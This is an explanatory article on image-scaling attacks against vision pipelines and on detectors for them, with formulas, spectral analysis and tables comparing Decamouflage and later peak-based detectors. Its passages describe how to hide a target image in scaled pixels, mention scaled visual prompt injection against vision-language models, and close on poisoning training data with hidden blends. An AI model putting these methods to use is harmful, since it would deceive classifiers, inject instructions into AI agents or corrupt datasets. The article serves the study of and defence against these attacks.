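# Detecting adversarial images, and why detectors of scaling artifacts can miss attacks on the whole pipeline

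## Adversarial images, the processing pipeline and what a detector does

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning system give a wrong output, or an output of the attacker's choosing. In images, the alteration can be too slight for a person to notice. Research grew quickly after 2014, when work on deep neural networks introduced the term "adversarial example", but *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) traces the field back to 2004 and e-mails that slipped past spam filters. Attacks can have physical consequences. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, mentions stop signs that a vision system misclassified as speed limit signs and autonomous vehicles that swerved into the opposite lane.

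A detector is a test meant to pick out adversarial images. How well it works depends a good deal on which part of the system the attacker targeted, and the model is only one part.

### One photograph through the pipeline

Suppose a photograph, X, is 672 × 672 pixels, but the classifier that will label it, such as the widely used ResNet-50, accepts only 224 × 224 images. Such a mismatch is normal. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) examined nine popular models and found that every one had a fixed input size. Even a self-driving model with a fixed set of recommended cameras needed resizing, because none of those cameras produced images of the size the model required.

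So the photograph passes through several steps. An optional filter h cleans up pixel values and leaves the size alone. A scaling algorithm g shrinks the result to a 224 × 224 image, x. The classifier f reads x and returns a label, "cat". Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, write the whole pipeline as a single function:

F(X) = f(g(h(X)))

If there is no filter, h returns X. The scaling ratio, the side length before scaling divided by the side length after it, is 672/224 = 3. The photograph has 451,584 pixels and the classifier receives 50,176, one for every nine. Many common scaling algorithms give some of those nine pixels far more weight than others, which an attacker can exploit.

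A person sees X, but the model receives only x. This is also true of vision-language models, which take images together with text. *Chameleon* (2025) describes image scaling as a ubiquitous preprocessing step in production AI systems. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) built images containing a written instruction that models could not recover at 512 × 512 pixels but could after drastic shrinking.

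### Three ways to attack it

An adversarial example, in the strict sense, exploits f alone. The attacker starts from the small image x and searches for a change δ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), while keeping δ as small as possible. Serban and colleagues give the usual formulation, with x′ for the altered image and ŷ for a wrong label:

minimize ‖x′ − x‖ₚ subject to f(x′) = ŷ

In a targeted attack the attacker chooses ŷ, while in an untargeted attack ŷ can be any wrong label. The subscript p specifies how to measure the change. For p = 0 the measure is the number of altered pixels, for p = 2 the Euclidean length of the change, and for p = ∞ the largest change to any single pixel value.

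An image-scaling attack leaves the classifier alone and exploits g. Xiao and colleagues introduced it with a picture of a sheep that turned into a wolf when scaled down. The sheep is the source image S, which a person sees at full size. The wolf is the target image T, which the attacker wants to appear after scaling. The attacker adds a change Δ to the source and solves

minimize ‖Δ‖₂² subject to ‖g(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε

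with every pixel kept inside its permitted range. In words: alter the sheep as little as possible, provided that no pixel of the shrunken image differs from the wolf by more than ε. Xiao and colleagues set ε at 1% of the maximum pixel value, which on the usual scale of 0 to 255 is about two and a half steps. The classifier then answers "wolf", and given what it received, it is right. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, point out that such an attack would succeed even against a network that was robust to adversarial examples. They also consider a local version, in which the target is the same picture as the source apart from a small patch in one corner.

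A joint attack takes both the scaling step and the model into account from the start of its search for an adversarial example. The attacker looks for a large image X′ that resembles X and for which F(X′) ≠ F(X). The attacker hides a small disturbance aimed at the classifier in the heavily weighted pixels, rather than a picture of a wolf, so the shrunken image can still look like a cat. Gao and colleagues distinguish this from the cruder procedure of first making an ordinary adversarial example at 224 × 224 and then hiding it in a large image with an image-scaling attack.

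Comparing a change to a 672 × 672 image with a change to a 224 × 224 image requires a common measure. Gao and colleagues use the scaled L2 size, which is the Euclidean length of the change divided by the scaling ratio. If each pixel of a change to the smaller image is copied into a 3 × 3 block, the sum of squares grows ninefold and the length threefold, but the change looks equally strong. Dividing by three restores the original length.

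### What the attacker has to know

The literature classifies attackers by what they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows its internals, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, which are sometimes a label with a confidence score and sometimes only the label. The table lists the attacker's knowledge and access for each attack.

| Attack | White-box attacker knows | Black-box attacker relies on |
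|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example against f | The model and its parameters | The model's answers to queries |
| Image-scaling attack against g | The scaling algorithm and the output size | Probe images that reveal both |
| Joint attack against F | The filter, the scaling algorithm and the model | A scaling step inferred from probes, then many queries to the whole pipeline |

The meaning of "white-box" differs between the rows. Serban and colleagues use it to mean complete knowledge of the model, whereas Xiao and colleagues use it for an attacker who knows the input size and the scaling algorithm but need not know any of the network's parameters. A claim that a defense holds in the white-box setting is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which meaning applies.

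The knowledge that an image-scaling attack requires is also easy to get. Developers mostly take their scaling code from a few public libraries, so an attacker has few possibilities to test. Xiao and colleagues considered 600 combinations of 100 input sizes, two libraries and three interpolation methods. They needed only 150 probe images because each could test four combinations. Gao and colleagues add that a deployed system rarely changes its scaling step, so an attacker can reuse the result, and they argue that the same kind of search would also uncover the filter h. The joint attack takes more queries. In their experiments, the attacker saw only the final label and was allowed between 1,000 and 25,000 queries per image.

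### Scores, thresholds and errors

A detector computes a score t(X) for each input and flags the input when the score crosses a threshold τ. One simple detector for image-scaling attacks shrinks the image, enlarges it back to its original size, and uses the mean squared difference between the result and the original as the score. The score is low for an ordinary photograph of a cat, which comes back blurred but recognizable, and high for the doctored image of a sheep, which comes back as a wolf. Other detectors measure similarity instead of difference, so they flag low scores.

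Choosing the threshold τ is harder. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses a common method for a detector whose score counts how many attack-related features an image triggers inside a vision-language model. The defender scores a set of clean images and chooses τ so that only a fraction α of them, for instance 2%, scores above it. This method requires no examples of attacks, which is useful because a defender seldom knows what the next attack will look like. However, the clean images must resemble those the system will receive later. If users send a different kind of photograph, the fraction of clean images scoring above τ may no longer be 2%.

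A detector's detection rate is the share of attacks that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging an input raises both rates. Some designs try to soften this trade-off by working in stages. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), which looks for attacks in sequences of similar queries, proposes a first stage with a low threshold, so that few attacks get through, and a second stage that filters out the false positives.

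Many papers also report accuracy, the share of all inputs that the detector classifies correctly. When a test contains equal numbers of attacks and harmless images,

accuracy = ½ × (detection rate + 1 − false positive rate)

The formula gives an accuracy of 50% whenever a detector flags attacks and harmless images at the same rate. This is true of a detector that flags nothing, one that flags everything and, on average, one that tosses a coin. Quiring and colleagues tested with 585 attacks and 585 harmless images for each scaling setup, and one older method had an accuracy of exactly 50% with no false positives. They call this comparable to random guessing, but the two figures together mean that the method flagged no attacks at all.

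Quiring and colleagues used half of their images to set each threshold, at a false positive rate of 1%, and the other half to measure performance. One percent of about 290 harmless images is about three images, so each threshold depends on very few images.

Accuracy on a balanced test can also overstate how useful a detector will be where attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million images, 100 of them attacks, and its detector has a detection rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%. It will flag 99 attacks and about 10,000 harmless images, so roughly one alarm in a hundred is real. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of detectors for jailbreaks (prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety rules), uses a false positive rate of 5% for comparison with earlier work and adds a stricter 1% as closer to deployment, where somebody has to deal with the alarms.

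### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack takes no account of the detector. *Beyond AUROC* assumes this kind of attacker, who submits published jailbreak prompts, has no access to the detector and does not optimize against it. An adaptive attacker knows the detector and designs the attack to evade it. In an adaptive image-scaling attack, the large image must still look like the source and the scaled image must still match the target, but the detector's score must also stay on the harmless side of the threshold. Meeting this third condition may make the attack fail one of the other two, so a careful test of an adaptive attack reports image quality and attack success as well as the detection rate.

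In its comparison of image detectors, *Learning to Verify* (2026) tests each detector with an attack optimized against that detector's own score, with thresholds set at a 5% false positive rate.

Being adaptive is separate from having white-box access. An attacker may know exactly how the detector computes its score but see only the classifier's labels. A joint attack is not necessarily adaptive. The search that Gao and colleagues describe accounts for the filter and the scaling step but has no term for a detector's score. If such an attack escapes a detector, it does so because it leaves less evidence for the detector to find.

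### Detection and prevention

A prevention defense changes the pipeline so that the attack fails even if nobody notices it. Against image-scaling attacks, the defender can switch to a scaling algorithm that gives every pixel the same weight, or add a filter h that rebuilds the heavily weighted pixels from their neighbors. If prevention works, the classifier receives an image of the sheep instead of the wolf.

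Quiring and colleagues give several reasons to detect attacks even when they can be prevented. With prevention alone, the operator of a system does not learn that somebody is attacking it, or who. Detection can reveal an attack while it is under way and may help to trace the attacker. It also allows an organization to check a stored dataset, which matters because an image-scaling attack can plant false material in training data. For example, a reviewer who opens the files at full size may see sheep labeled "sheep" while the model trains on wolves. A single check may also suit a real-time system better, because scaling algorithms that resist the attack run more slowly than vulnerable ones. Finally, the owner of a proprietary system may be unable to replace its components.

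A detector responds to evidence of an attack but does not fix the flaw in the scaling step. Gao and colleagues argue that defenders should repair the weakness an attack exploits instead of blocking only the attack they know about. Quiring and colleagues recommend using both detection and prevention.

A published detection rate is measured on a particular set of images, at a particular threshold and against an attacker who behaves in a particular way. Quiring and colleagues left the joint attack out of their tests because it depends on the model, which they said puts it in a different threat scenario. That is a reasonable way to limit a study, but an attacker has no reason to stay within the limit, so a high detection rate in a paper may not hold for the next attacker.

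## Signal analysis of the trace left by image-scaling attacks

*Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) explained why scaling can turn a picture of a sheep into a picture of a wolf. Many scaling algorithms compute each pixel of the small image from a few pixels of the large one and give the others little or no weight, so an attacker who rewrites those few pixels controls the result. Because these pixels lie on a regular grid, rewriting them leaves a regular trace, and signal analysis can predict where the trace will appear in the image's frequency spectrum.

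### Which pixels count

Common libraries shrink an image in two passes, first horizontally and then vertically. Each pass computes weighted sums, so the scaling step g amounts to multiplying the source image S by two fixed matrices:

g(S) = L · S · R

When a 672 × 672 photograph is scaled down to 224 × 224, L has 224 rows and 672 columns, and R has 672 rows and 224 columns. Each row of L holds the weights for one row of the output. The weights depend on the algorithm and the two image sizes but not on the picture. Xiao and colleagues give an example in which the Pillow library's bilinear algorithm reduces four pixels to two. The first output pixel is 3/7 of the first input pixel, 3/7 of the second, 1/7 of the third and none of the fourth. The second output pixel uses the same weights in reverse order. An attacker without the source code can scale a black image with a diagonal line of white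 pixels and read the weights from the output, apart from small rounding errors.

Nearest-neighbor scaling has the simplest matrix. Each row of L contains a single 1 and 671 zeros. At a scaling ratio of 3, the algorithm copies one pixel from every 3 × 3 block and discards the other eight.

The same operation can be written as a convolution, which makes it easier to compare algorithms. A kernel w is a function that gives the pixels near a sampling point their weights. To shrink a row of pixels s, the algorithm places the kernel at regular intervals along the row and takes a weighted sum each time:

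output(p) = Σᵤ w(pβ − u) · s(u)

The interval between kernel positions is the scaling ratio, β. The kernel width, σ, is the number of pixels it covers. If β is larger than σ, the kernel skips the pixels between one position and the next, so they have no effect on the output. Quiring, Klein and colleagues illustrate this with a row of nine pixels and a kernel of width 2. The first output pixel is the average of the third and fourth input pixels, the second is a copy of the seventh, and the other six input pixels have no effect.

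For a square image, the share r of pixels that the algorithm reads has an upper bound:

r ≤ (σ/β)²

The bound exceeds 1 when kernels overlap. The table gives the kernel widths that Quiring, Klein and colleagues found in the source code of OpenCV 4.1, TensorFlow 1.14 and Pillow 6.0, with the bound worked out for a ratio of 5.

| Algorithm | Width in OpenCV and TensorFlow | Width in Pillow | Most pixels read at ratio 5, OpenCV and TensorFlow |
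|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbor | 1 | 1 | 4% |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2β | 16% |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4β | 64% |
| Area | β | β | 100% |

Pillow widens most of its kernels as the downscaling ratio grows, and area scaling averages every pixel in a block, so these algorithms skip no source pixels. The fixed-width kernels in OpenCV and TensorFlow skip pixels once the ratio is large enough. An attacker usually cannot choose the kernel but can raise the ratio by using a larger source image.

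The bound can also make an algorithm look safer than it is. At a ratio of 3, it allows bilinear scaling to read four pixels in nine and bicubic scaling to read all of them. However, Quiring and colleagues (2023) note that OpenCV and TensorFlow effectively perform nearest-neighbor scaling whenever the ratio is an odd whole number. At these ratios, each sampling point falls exactly on a pixel, and both kernels are zero at distances of one or more whole pixels. The example of one pixel in nine therefore applies to all three algorithms in those libraries.

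Whether a person notices the attack depends on how sparse the important pixels are. With a kernel of width 1, Quiring, Klein and colleagues could hide a cat in another picture at a ratio of 4, but at 1.3 the large image became a mixture of the two. When they kept the ratio at 4 and widened the kernel to 2, the cat became visible. They also showed attack images to 36 people, who missed the hidden picture in most of the images for attacks on OpenCV and TensorFlow at ratios above 5.

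### The smallest change that works

With the two matrices in place of g, the attacker's search for the smallest change Δ becomes:

minimize ‖Δ‖₂² subject to ‖L(S + Δ)R − T‖∞ ≤ ε

For nearest-neighbor scaling, the attacker can find the solution without optimization software. Suppose the algorithm reads a pixel with a value of 200, the target value is 80, and ε is 2.55. The attacker lowers the pixel to just under 83 and leaves its eight neighbors unchanged, because changing them would make Δ larger without affecting the output.

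With wider kernels, several pixels contribute to each output value. At a ratio of 4, OpenCV's bilinear algorithm samples halfway between two pixels in each direction and averages a 2 × 2 square. The smallest change that raises this average by ten levels is to raise all four pixels by ten. The attack then alters four of every sixteen pixels instead of one, but the altered pixels still form a regular pattern.

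For a general kernel, the task is a quadratic program, an optimization problem with a squared objective and linear constraints. Solving it for the whole photograph at once would involve 451,584 unknowns in each color channel. Xiao and colleagues reduce the work by reversing the two passes of the scaling algorithm. They first shrink the source horizontally and alter each column of the result so that it scales to the corresponding column of the target. Then they alter each row of the full-size source so that it scales to the corresponding row of the altered intermediate image. For the 672 × 672 photograph, they solve a separate problem with 672 unknowns for each of 224 columns and 672 rows, which is slightly less precise than solving for the whole image at once.

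Some rows and columns have no solution within a tight tolerance, so Quiring, Klein and colleagues raised the tolerance, ε, step by step from 1 to as much as 50 until the solver succeeded. The hidden picture may therefore match the target less exactly in places.

### From a grid to a repeating spectrum

A frequency spectrum describes an image as a sum of waves. Each entry gives the strength of one wave, and its position gives the number of cycles the wave completes across the image's width and height. Frequency zero, which corresponds to the total brightness, is usually at the center of the spectrum, with fine detail toward the corners.

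Take a single row of the photograph, with nearest-neighbor scaling at a ratio of 3, and ignore the small tolerance ε. The change Δ is zero everywhere except at every third pixel. There it equals d(j), the difference between pixel j of the target and pixel j of the scaled-down source. The spectrum of the change is

Δ̂(k) = Σⱼ d(j) · exp(−2πi · k · 3j/672) = Σⱼ d(j) · exp(−2πi · kj/224)

The expression on the right is the spectrum of d, a row of only 224 pixels. Adding 224 to k multiplies each term by exp(−2πi · j), which equals 1 for any whole number j, so

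Δ̂(k + 224) = Δ̂(k)

The 672 frequencies of the change therefore contain three identical copies of the small row's spectrum. If the algorithm reads the second pixel of each block instead of the first, the waves change in phase but not in strength.

Inserting zeros between samples creates high-frequency copies of a signal's spectrum, a familiar result in signal processing. Zhang, Karaman and Chang (2019), in *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images*, prove it for a ratio of 2, where a zero follows each sample. *Watch your Up-Convolution* (2020) describes the same copies after "bed of nails" upsampling, another name for inserting zeros. Both papers are about image-generating neural networks, which often enlarge a small image this way. The change made by an attack on nearest-neighbor scaling has the same structure, since it is a small difference image with zeros inserted between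 its pixels.

In two dimensions, the nine copies form a three-by-three grid. One lies at the center of the spectrum, on top of the photograph's own low frequencies. The other eight surround it, with their centers 224 steps away horizontally, vertically or both. Most of a picture's energy is in its low frequencies, so each copy is brightest in the middle and appears as a peak.

Quiring, Klein and colleagues call the attack "targeted aliasing". Aliasing happens when samples are too far apart to distinguish a fast wave from a slow one. If only every third pixel is read, a wave with 225 cycles across 672 pixels gives the same values as a wave with one cycle. Much of the wolf is stored in such fast waves, which look like faint grain at full size and turn into broad shapes after scaling. The central copy leaves a ghost of the wolf in the large image at one ninth of the wolf's full strength, because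 changing one pixel in a 3 × 3 block shifts the block's average by a ninth of the change. At a scaling ratio of 5, the ghost would be at one twenty-fifth.

### Peak positions at whole and fractional ratios

Quiring and colleagues turn the analysis into a formula. Let the original image have height m and width n, the scaled image height m′ and width n′, and the center of the spectrum coordinates (cₘ, cₙ). A scaling attack should leave peaks at

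(u, v) = (cₘ + k₁m′, cₙ + k₂n′)

where k₁ and k₂ are whole numbers, positive, negative or zero, from −β/2 to β/2 in their respective directions. In the 672-pixel example the center has index 336 and each k can be −1, 0 or 1. The peaks lie at indices 112, 336 and 560 in both directions, which gives the eight positions around the center.

The formula comes from a simplified image that has one value on the grid and another everywhere else, a model adapted from one that other researchers had used for JPEG compression. Such an image produces isolated points in the spectrum. A real attack changes each grid pixel by a different amount, which spreads some energy around each point, as the copied spectra do in the derivation above.

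When the ratio is not a whole number, as with many image sizes, the distance between the pixels that the algorithm reads alternates, which adds a second regular pattern to the first. Quiring and colleagues find that this creates additional, smaller peaks, while the main peaks stay at the positions given by the formula.

For example, shrinking a 560-pixel image to 224 pixels gives a ratio of 2.5. Nearest-neighbor scaling then reads pixels that are alternately two and three apart along each row, so its pattern repeats every five pixels and can produce peaks at multiples of 560/5 = 112 frequency steps from the center of the spectrum. If the attack changes every pixel the scaler reads by the same amount, the peak at 224 steps, which the formula covers, is about 81% as tall as the central peak in the spectrum of the change alone. The extra peak at 112 steps is about 31% as tall as that central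 peak.

### How high the peaks are

The formula gives positions but not heights. The heights follow from the same sum, in a derivation that goes beyond the one in Quiring and colleagues. At the middle of each copy, every wave factor equals 1, so the height is simply the total of all the differences:

|Δ̂| = |Σ d|

A large change of consistent sign gives a high peak. If the hidden picture is brighter than the source in some places and darker in others, the differences partly cancel at the exact middle of the copy, but broad light and dark areas still produce strong entries a step or two away. Fine, irregular differences spread their energy over the entire copy and leave no distinct peak, even when they are large.

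A peak also has to rise above what the photograph already contains at that frequency. *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (2026) describes how the power of natural images falls with frequency according to a power law, which makes high-frequency peaks easier to distinguish. If power falls with the square of frequency and the photograph's brightness has a standard deviation of 60 levels, a 672 × 672 image has a typical strength of roughly 19,000 at 224 steps from the center of its spectrum. The table compares this background with the peaks from four changes made through nearest-neighbor scaling. The figures are calculated from assumed brightness values, not measured.

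| Change to the scaled image | Approximate height near the expected position | Compared with the background |
|---|---|---|
| A different photograph, on average 20 levels brighter | 1,000,000 | 52 times |
| The same photograph blended in at 30% opacity | 300,000 | 16 times |
| A black square of 225 pixels, 100 levels darker than what it covers | 22,500 | 1.2 times |
| Irregular noise over the whole image, with a standard deviation of 4 levels | 900 | 0.05 times |

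Replacing the whole picture leaves obvious peaks. The peaks from a small square barely reach the background level, and the trace of noise can't be distinguished from the background. The slight disturbance hidden by a joint attack is closer to the noise than to a whole replaced picture.

Experiments by Quiring and colleagues agree with this ordering. They blended targets into the scaled source at 30% opacity and still found clear periodic peaks. The peaks were weaker for small patches, which they used as backdoors, marks planted in training images so that a model later responds to the same mark. A rainbow-colored patch was harder to detect than a plain black one, and they attribute this to its mixed filling, which weakens the peaks. In terms of the derivation, the patch's positive and negative differences partly cancel.

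The kernel also affects the heights of the peaks. Zhang and colleagues point out that smoothing after the insertion of zeros weakens the high-frequency copies. An attack on bilinear scaling at a ratio of 4 changes 2 × 2 squares instead of single pixels, which has a similar smoothing effect but also changes four times as many pixels. By the same calculation, the nearest peaks along each axis are about 2.8 times as high as those from an attack on nearest-neighbor scaling, while the peaks at the very edge of the spectrum vanish. Similarly, Quiring and colleagues found that peaks from small patches became more prominent with bilinear and bicubic scaling because the attacker had to alter more pixels.

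### Peaks that have another cause

The spectrum of a change confined to the grid must repeat at these intervals. But a defender has only the finished image, whose spectrum is the sum of the photograph's spectrum and the change's. Where the two are similar in strength, they can reinforce or cancel each other. The attacker can also alter pixels that the scaling algorithm ignores. This makes the change larger than necessary, but it can weaken the peaks because the change is no longer confined to the grid.

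Harmless photographs can also have peaks in their spectra. Quiring and colleagues show two unmodified examples from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs used in computer vision research. In one, the regular pattern of a car's radiator grill causes the peaks. An earlier detector counted peaks wherever they occurred and would have flagged both pictures. Checking only the positions where an attack would produce peaks avoids many of these false alarms, because most patterns repeat at some other interval, but it cannot avoid all of them. At a ratio of 3, a grill with bars three pixels apart would put a peak exactly where an attack does. Bars nine pixels apart could do so too, since a pattern with sharp edges also contains waves at three times its basic frequency.

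Generated images are a more common source of confusion. Zhang and colleagues found bright spots at one quarter and three quarters of the width and height of the spectrum of a generated face. *Beyond Spectral Peaks* (2025) reports that synthetic images often have pronounced peaks at periods of 4, 8 or 16 pixels after a filter has removed most of the visible content. A scaling attack also produces a period of 4 pixels when the image shrinks by a factor of 4, for example from 896 pixels to 224. A harmless generated image of that original size can therefore have peaks at the positions the formula gives for an attack, so a defender who receives many such images would have to judge by the height of the peaks or by other evidence.

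## Tests of scaling-artifact detectors on fixed attacks

A defender can look for a hidden picture by searching the image's frequency spectrum for the peaks that an attack should leave, or by comparing the large image with its scaled-down version, which should show the same subject if there was no attack. Researchers built detectors of both kinds between 2019 and 2023 and tested them mainly on fixed attacks.

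### Comparing an image with its rescaled copy

In 2019, Xiao and colleagues proposed the first two detectors. Both shrink a copy of the image, enlarge it, and compare it in grayscale with the original.

The histogram detector counts the pixels that have each of the 256 possible gray values. It treats the counts for the two versions as vectors, v₁ and v₂, and uses their cosine similarity as the score:

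s = (v₁ · v₂) / (‖v₁‖ · ‖v₂‖)

The score is 1 when both versions have the same proportions of gray values. Xiao and colleagues obtained 0.96 for an ordinary photograph of a sheep and 0.50 for the same photograph with a wolf hidden in it.

A histogram doesn't record where the pixels are, so the color-scattering detector adds some information about position. For each gray value, it computes the average distance between the pixels with that value and the center of the image. It then compares the two lists of 256 averages in the same way. Both measures still discard a lot of information about the image. For example, a photograph and its mirror image have identical histograms and average distances.

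Xiao and colleagues tested the detectors on attack images made by hiding a wolf, a human face and a cat, one at a time, in each of 935 photographs. They concluded that both detectors worked in most cases, but they published the spread of the similarity scores and no detection rates.

*Decamouflage* (Kim, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) also shrinks and enlarges the image but compares the two versions directly. One score is the mean squared difference between corresponding pixels. The other is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images.

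### Decamouflage

Decamouflage combines this rescaling check with two other methods. The first applies a minimum filter, which replaces each pixel with the darkest value in a small neighborhood, such as a 2 × 2 block. The filter spreads out the attacker's pixels where they are darker than their neighbors, so the hidden picture begins to show. The detector then compares the filtered image with the original, again by mean squared difference or SSIM. Kim and colleagues also looked at median and maximum filters but found the minimum filter revealed the hidden picture best.

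The other method computes the image's frequency spectrum, removes everything beyond a chosen radius from the center, turns the rest into a black-and-white image and counts the separate bright spots. A harmless photograph should have one spot, in the middle, so the detector flags any image with two or more.

An image counts as an attack when at least two of the three methods flag it. On an ordinary desktop computer, the peak count took 3 milliseconds per image and the slowest option, the minimum filter with SSIM, took 174 milliseconds.

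Kim and colleagues chose the thresholds on 1,000 photographs from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and tested the detectors on a different collection, Caltech 256, with 1,000 photographs and 1,000 attack images. They made the attacks with the code that Xiao and colleagues had released. They set the thresholds for the rescaling and filtering checks in two settings. In the white-box setting, they had examples of attacks and chose the threshold that best separated attack images from harmless photographs. In the black-box setting, they had no such examples and set the threshold to flag a fixed percentage of the harmless photographs. The two terms here describe what the defender knows about the attack.

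For the rescaling check, the first procedure gave a threshold of about 1,715 for the mean squared difference, or a typical difference of 41 brightness levels per pixel. The harmless photographs averaged 219, or about 15 levels, well below the threshold. Together, the three methods were 99.9% accurate with examples of attacks and 99.8% accurate without them.

Most of the few attack images that escaped detection did not receive the attacker's intended label when Kim and colleagues submitted them to three commercial image-recognition services. The researchers concluded that it would be very hard to make an attack image that evades Decamouflage and still works. But these images were not designed to evade detection, so they are weak evidence of how hard evasion would be for an attacker who attempts it.

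### Detectors that use the pixel grid

The minimum filter treats every pixel alike, and the peak count accepts a peak anywhere inside its radius. In 2023, Quiring and colleagues objected that neither method uses the defender's knowledge of which pixels the scaling algorithm reads. They designed five detectors that use this knowledge or a better comparison of images.

The peak-spectrum detector places a small square window around each position in the spectrum where an attack should produce a peak, leaving out the center, which is bright in any image. It averages all the values in the windows and finds the percentile rank of that average within the whole spectrum. A rank near the top suggests an attack. Because the score is a rank, it does not depend directly on the photograph's contrast.

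The peak-distance detector divides the spectrum into one section for each expected peak. It finds the brightest point in each section, measures how far that point lies from the expected position and averages the distances. In a 672 × 672 image that a system will scale to 224 × 224, each section is 224 steps wide. A photograph's power falls with frequency, so in a harmless image the brightest point of each section usually lies at the side or corner nearest the center of the spectrum, more than 100 steps from the expected position. In an attack image, the average distance is small.

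The clean filter works directly on pixels, and its main step comes from a prevention defense that Quiring, Klein and colleagues proposed in 2020. It replaces every pixel that the scaling algorithm reads with either the median of the surrounding pixels or the value of one of them chosen at random. If an attacker has lowered a pixel from 200 to 83 and left its neighbors near 200, the median filter restores it to about 200. The detector then compares the filtered image with the one it received, and a large difference suggests that someone tampered with the pixels that the scaling algorithm reads.

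A change to one corner of an image barely affects a score averaged over the whole image, so two further detectors work on patches. The patch-clean filter makes two small images, one by scaling the input directly and one by scaling it after filtering. It compares them patch by patch and subtracts the lowest similarity from the average. If an attacker has altered a single area, one or two patches match badly while the others match well, so the difference is large. The targeted patch-clean filter works at full size and uses only the pixels in each patch that the scaling algorithm reads.

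Quiring and colleagues also revived a score for the rescaling check that Decamouflage had rejected. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, is the mean squared difference (MSE) on a logarithmic scale:

PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255) − 10 log₁₀(MSE)

A high peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) means that two images are similar. Kim and colleagues reported that PSNR could not separate attack images from harmless ones, although the mean squared difference separated them almost perfectly. Both results cannot be right, because PSNR is calculated from the mean squared difference. A mean squared difference of 1,715, for example, corresponds to a PSNR of 15.8 decibels, so thresholds set at these two values classify every image the same way. Quiring and colleagues found identical accuracy for the two measures and suspect an integer overflow in the earlier code, an error in which a result too large or too small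 for its storage format wraps around to a wrong value.

### The 2023 comparison on whole-image attacks

Quiring and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs of unrelated photographs from ImageNet and hid one of each pair in the other. They kept only successful attacks, which left 585 for each of seven setups: nearest-neighbor, bilinear and bicubic scaling in OpenCV and TensorFlow, and nearest-neighbor scaling in Pillow. They set every threshold for a false positive rate of 1%.

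The researchers used some of the attack images to tune settings such as the size of the spectral windows. This favored the detectors, because they were tested on an attack they had been tuned for.

The table gives accuracy averaged over the seven setups for the whole-image attack and two harder cases. In one, the attacker blends the target into the scaled source at 30% opacity. In the other, they hide a small black square. The published results for the blended target include only detectors that exceeded 60%.

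| Detector | Whole image | Blended at 30% | Small black square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak distance | 100.0% | 99.7% | 81.0% |
| Peak spectrum | 99.9% | 99.7% | 89.8% |
| Clean filter, median with SSIM | 99.8% | 93.5% | 50.2% |
| Rescaling, histogram | 98.9% | 92.5% | 50.4% |
| Rescaling, PSNR or mean squared difference | 98.5% | 60% or less | 49.7% |
| Targeted patch-clean filter | 96.5% | 60% or less | 76.4% |
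| Rescaling, color scattering | 55.9% | 60% or less | 51.6% |
| Peak count | 50.0% | 60% or less | 50.0% |
| Patch-clean filter | 50.0% | 60% or less | 75.7% |

Several quite different detectors found nearly all of the whole-image attacks. The histogram also did well, although Kim and colleagues had dismissed it as invalid for this purpose. The patch-clean filter failed, probably because it looks for one patch that stands out. When the attacker replaces the whole image, all the patches match badly, so none stands out.

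Each setup had about 292 attack images in the half reserved for testing, so a detector that scored 100% could plausibly still have a true miss rate as high as 1%. Pooling the seven setups reduces this uncertainty less than it might seem, because the attacks draw on the same collection of photographs.

The choice of comparison also affected the clean filter's results. With the median filter, SSIM gave 99.8% and PSNR 94.3%. In TensorFlow, the PSNR version fell from 98.8% for nearest-neighbor scaling to 87.2% for bicubic. Bicubic scaling reads more pixels, so the filter rebuilds more of them and also changes harmless photographs more. The two frequency detectors reached 100% for all three TensorFlow scaling algorithms.

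### Why the older detectors did worse

The 2023 comparison found lower figures for Decamouflage than most of those reported earlier. The table compares the two studies. The Decamouflage figures for rescaling and filtering come from thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless photographs, which is close to the 2023 procedure.

| Method | Kim and colleagues | Quiring and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling, mean squared difference | 99.5% | 98.5% |
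| Rescaling, SSIM | 99.5% | 76.2% |
| Minimum filter, SSIM | 99.2% | 85.2% |
| Minimum filter, mean squared difference | 98.4% | 64.7% |
| Peak count | 98.9% | 50.0% |

The peak count's performance fell furthest. Kim and colleagues had some reason to trust it, since 99.3% of the originals they used to choose thresholds had a single bright spot and 98.2% of the attack images used for the same purpose had more than one. They took this to be an inherent property of the attack and set the limit at two spots for every dataset.

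Quiring and colleagues attribute the failure to natural peaks in harmless photographs. They also tested a version that learned its limit from the new data. Its accuracy rose to 76.7%, which implies that it flagged about 55% of attacks. One would expect this if many harmless ImageNet photographs had two or more bright spots and attack images usually had still more.

However, the published error rates do not fit that explanation. Natural peaks should cause false alarms, but the original peak count flagged neither harmless images nor attacks. The step that removes high frequencies could explain this, because the main peaks in these tests lay at least 224 steps from the center, and a smaller radius would have deleted them before counting. Kim and colleagues do not state what radius they used, so the cause remains unclear. Both possible explanations involve a setting that suited one collection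 of images but not another.

### Faint blends

A hidden picture can be blended faintly into the source instead of replacing it completely. In *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, Quiring and Rieck (2020) used such blends to corrupt training data. Suppose an attacker wants a network to classify one particular photograph of a dog as a cat. The attacker blends the dog at 30% opacity into many cat pictures and keeps their correct label, "cat", so the network learns to associate the dog's features with cats. A reviewer could normally see the faint dog, but an image-scaling attack hides it until the training program shrinks the pictures.

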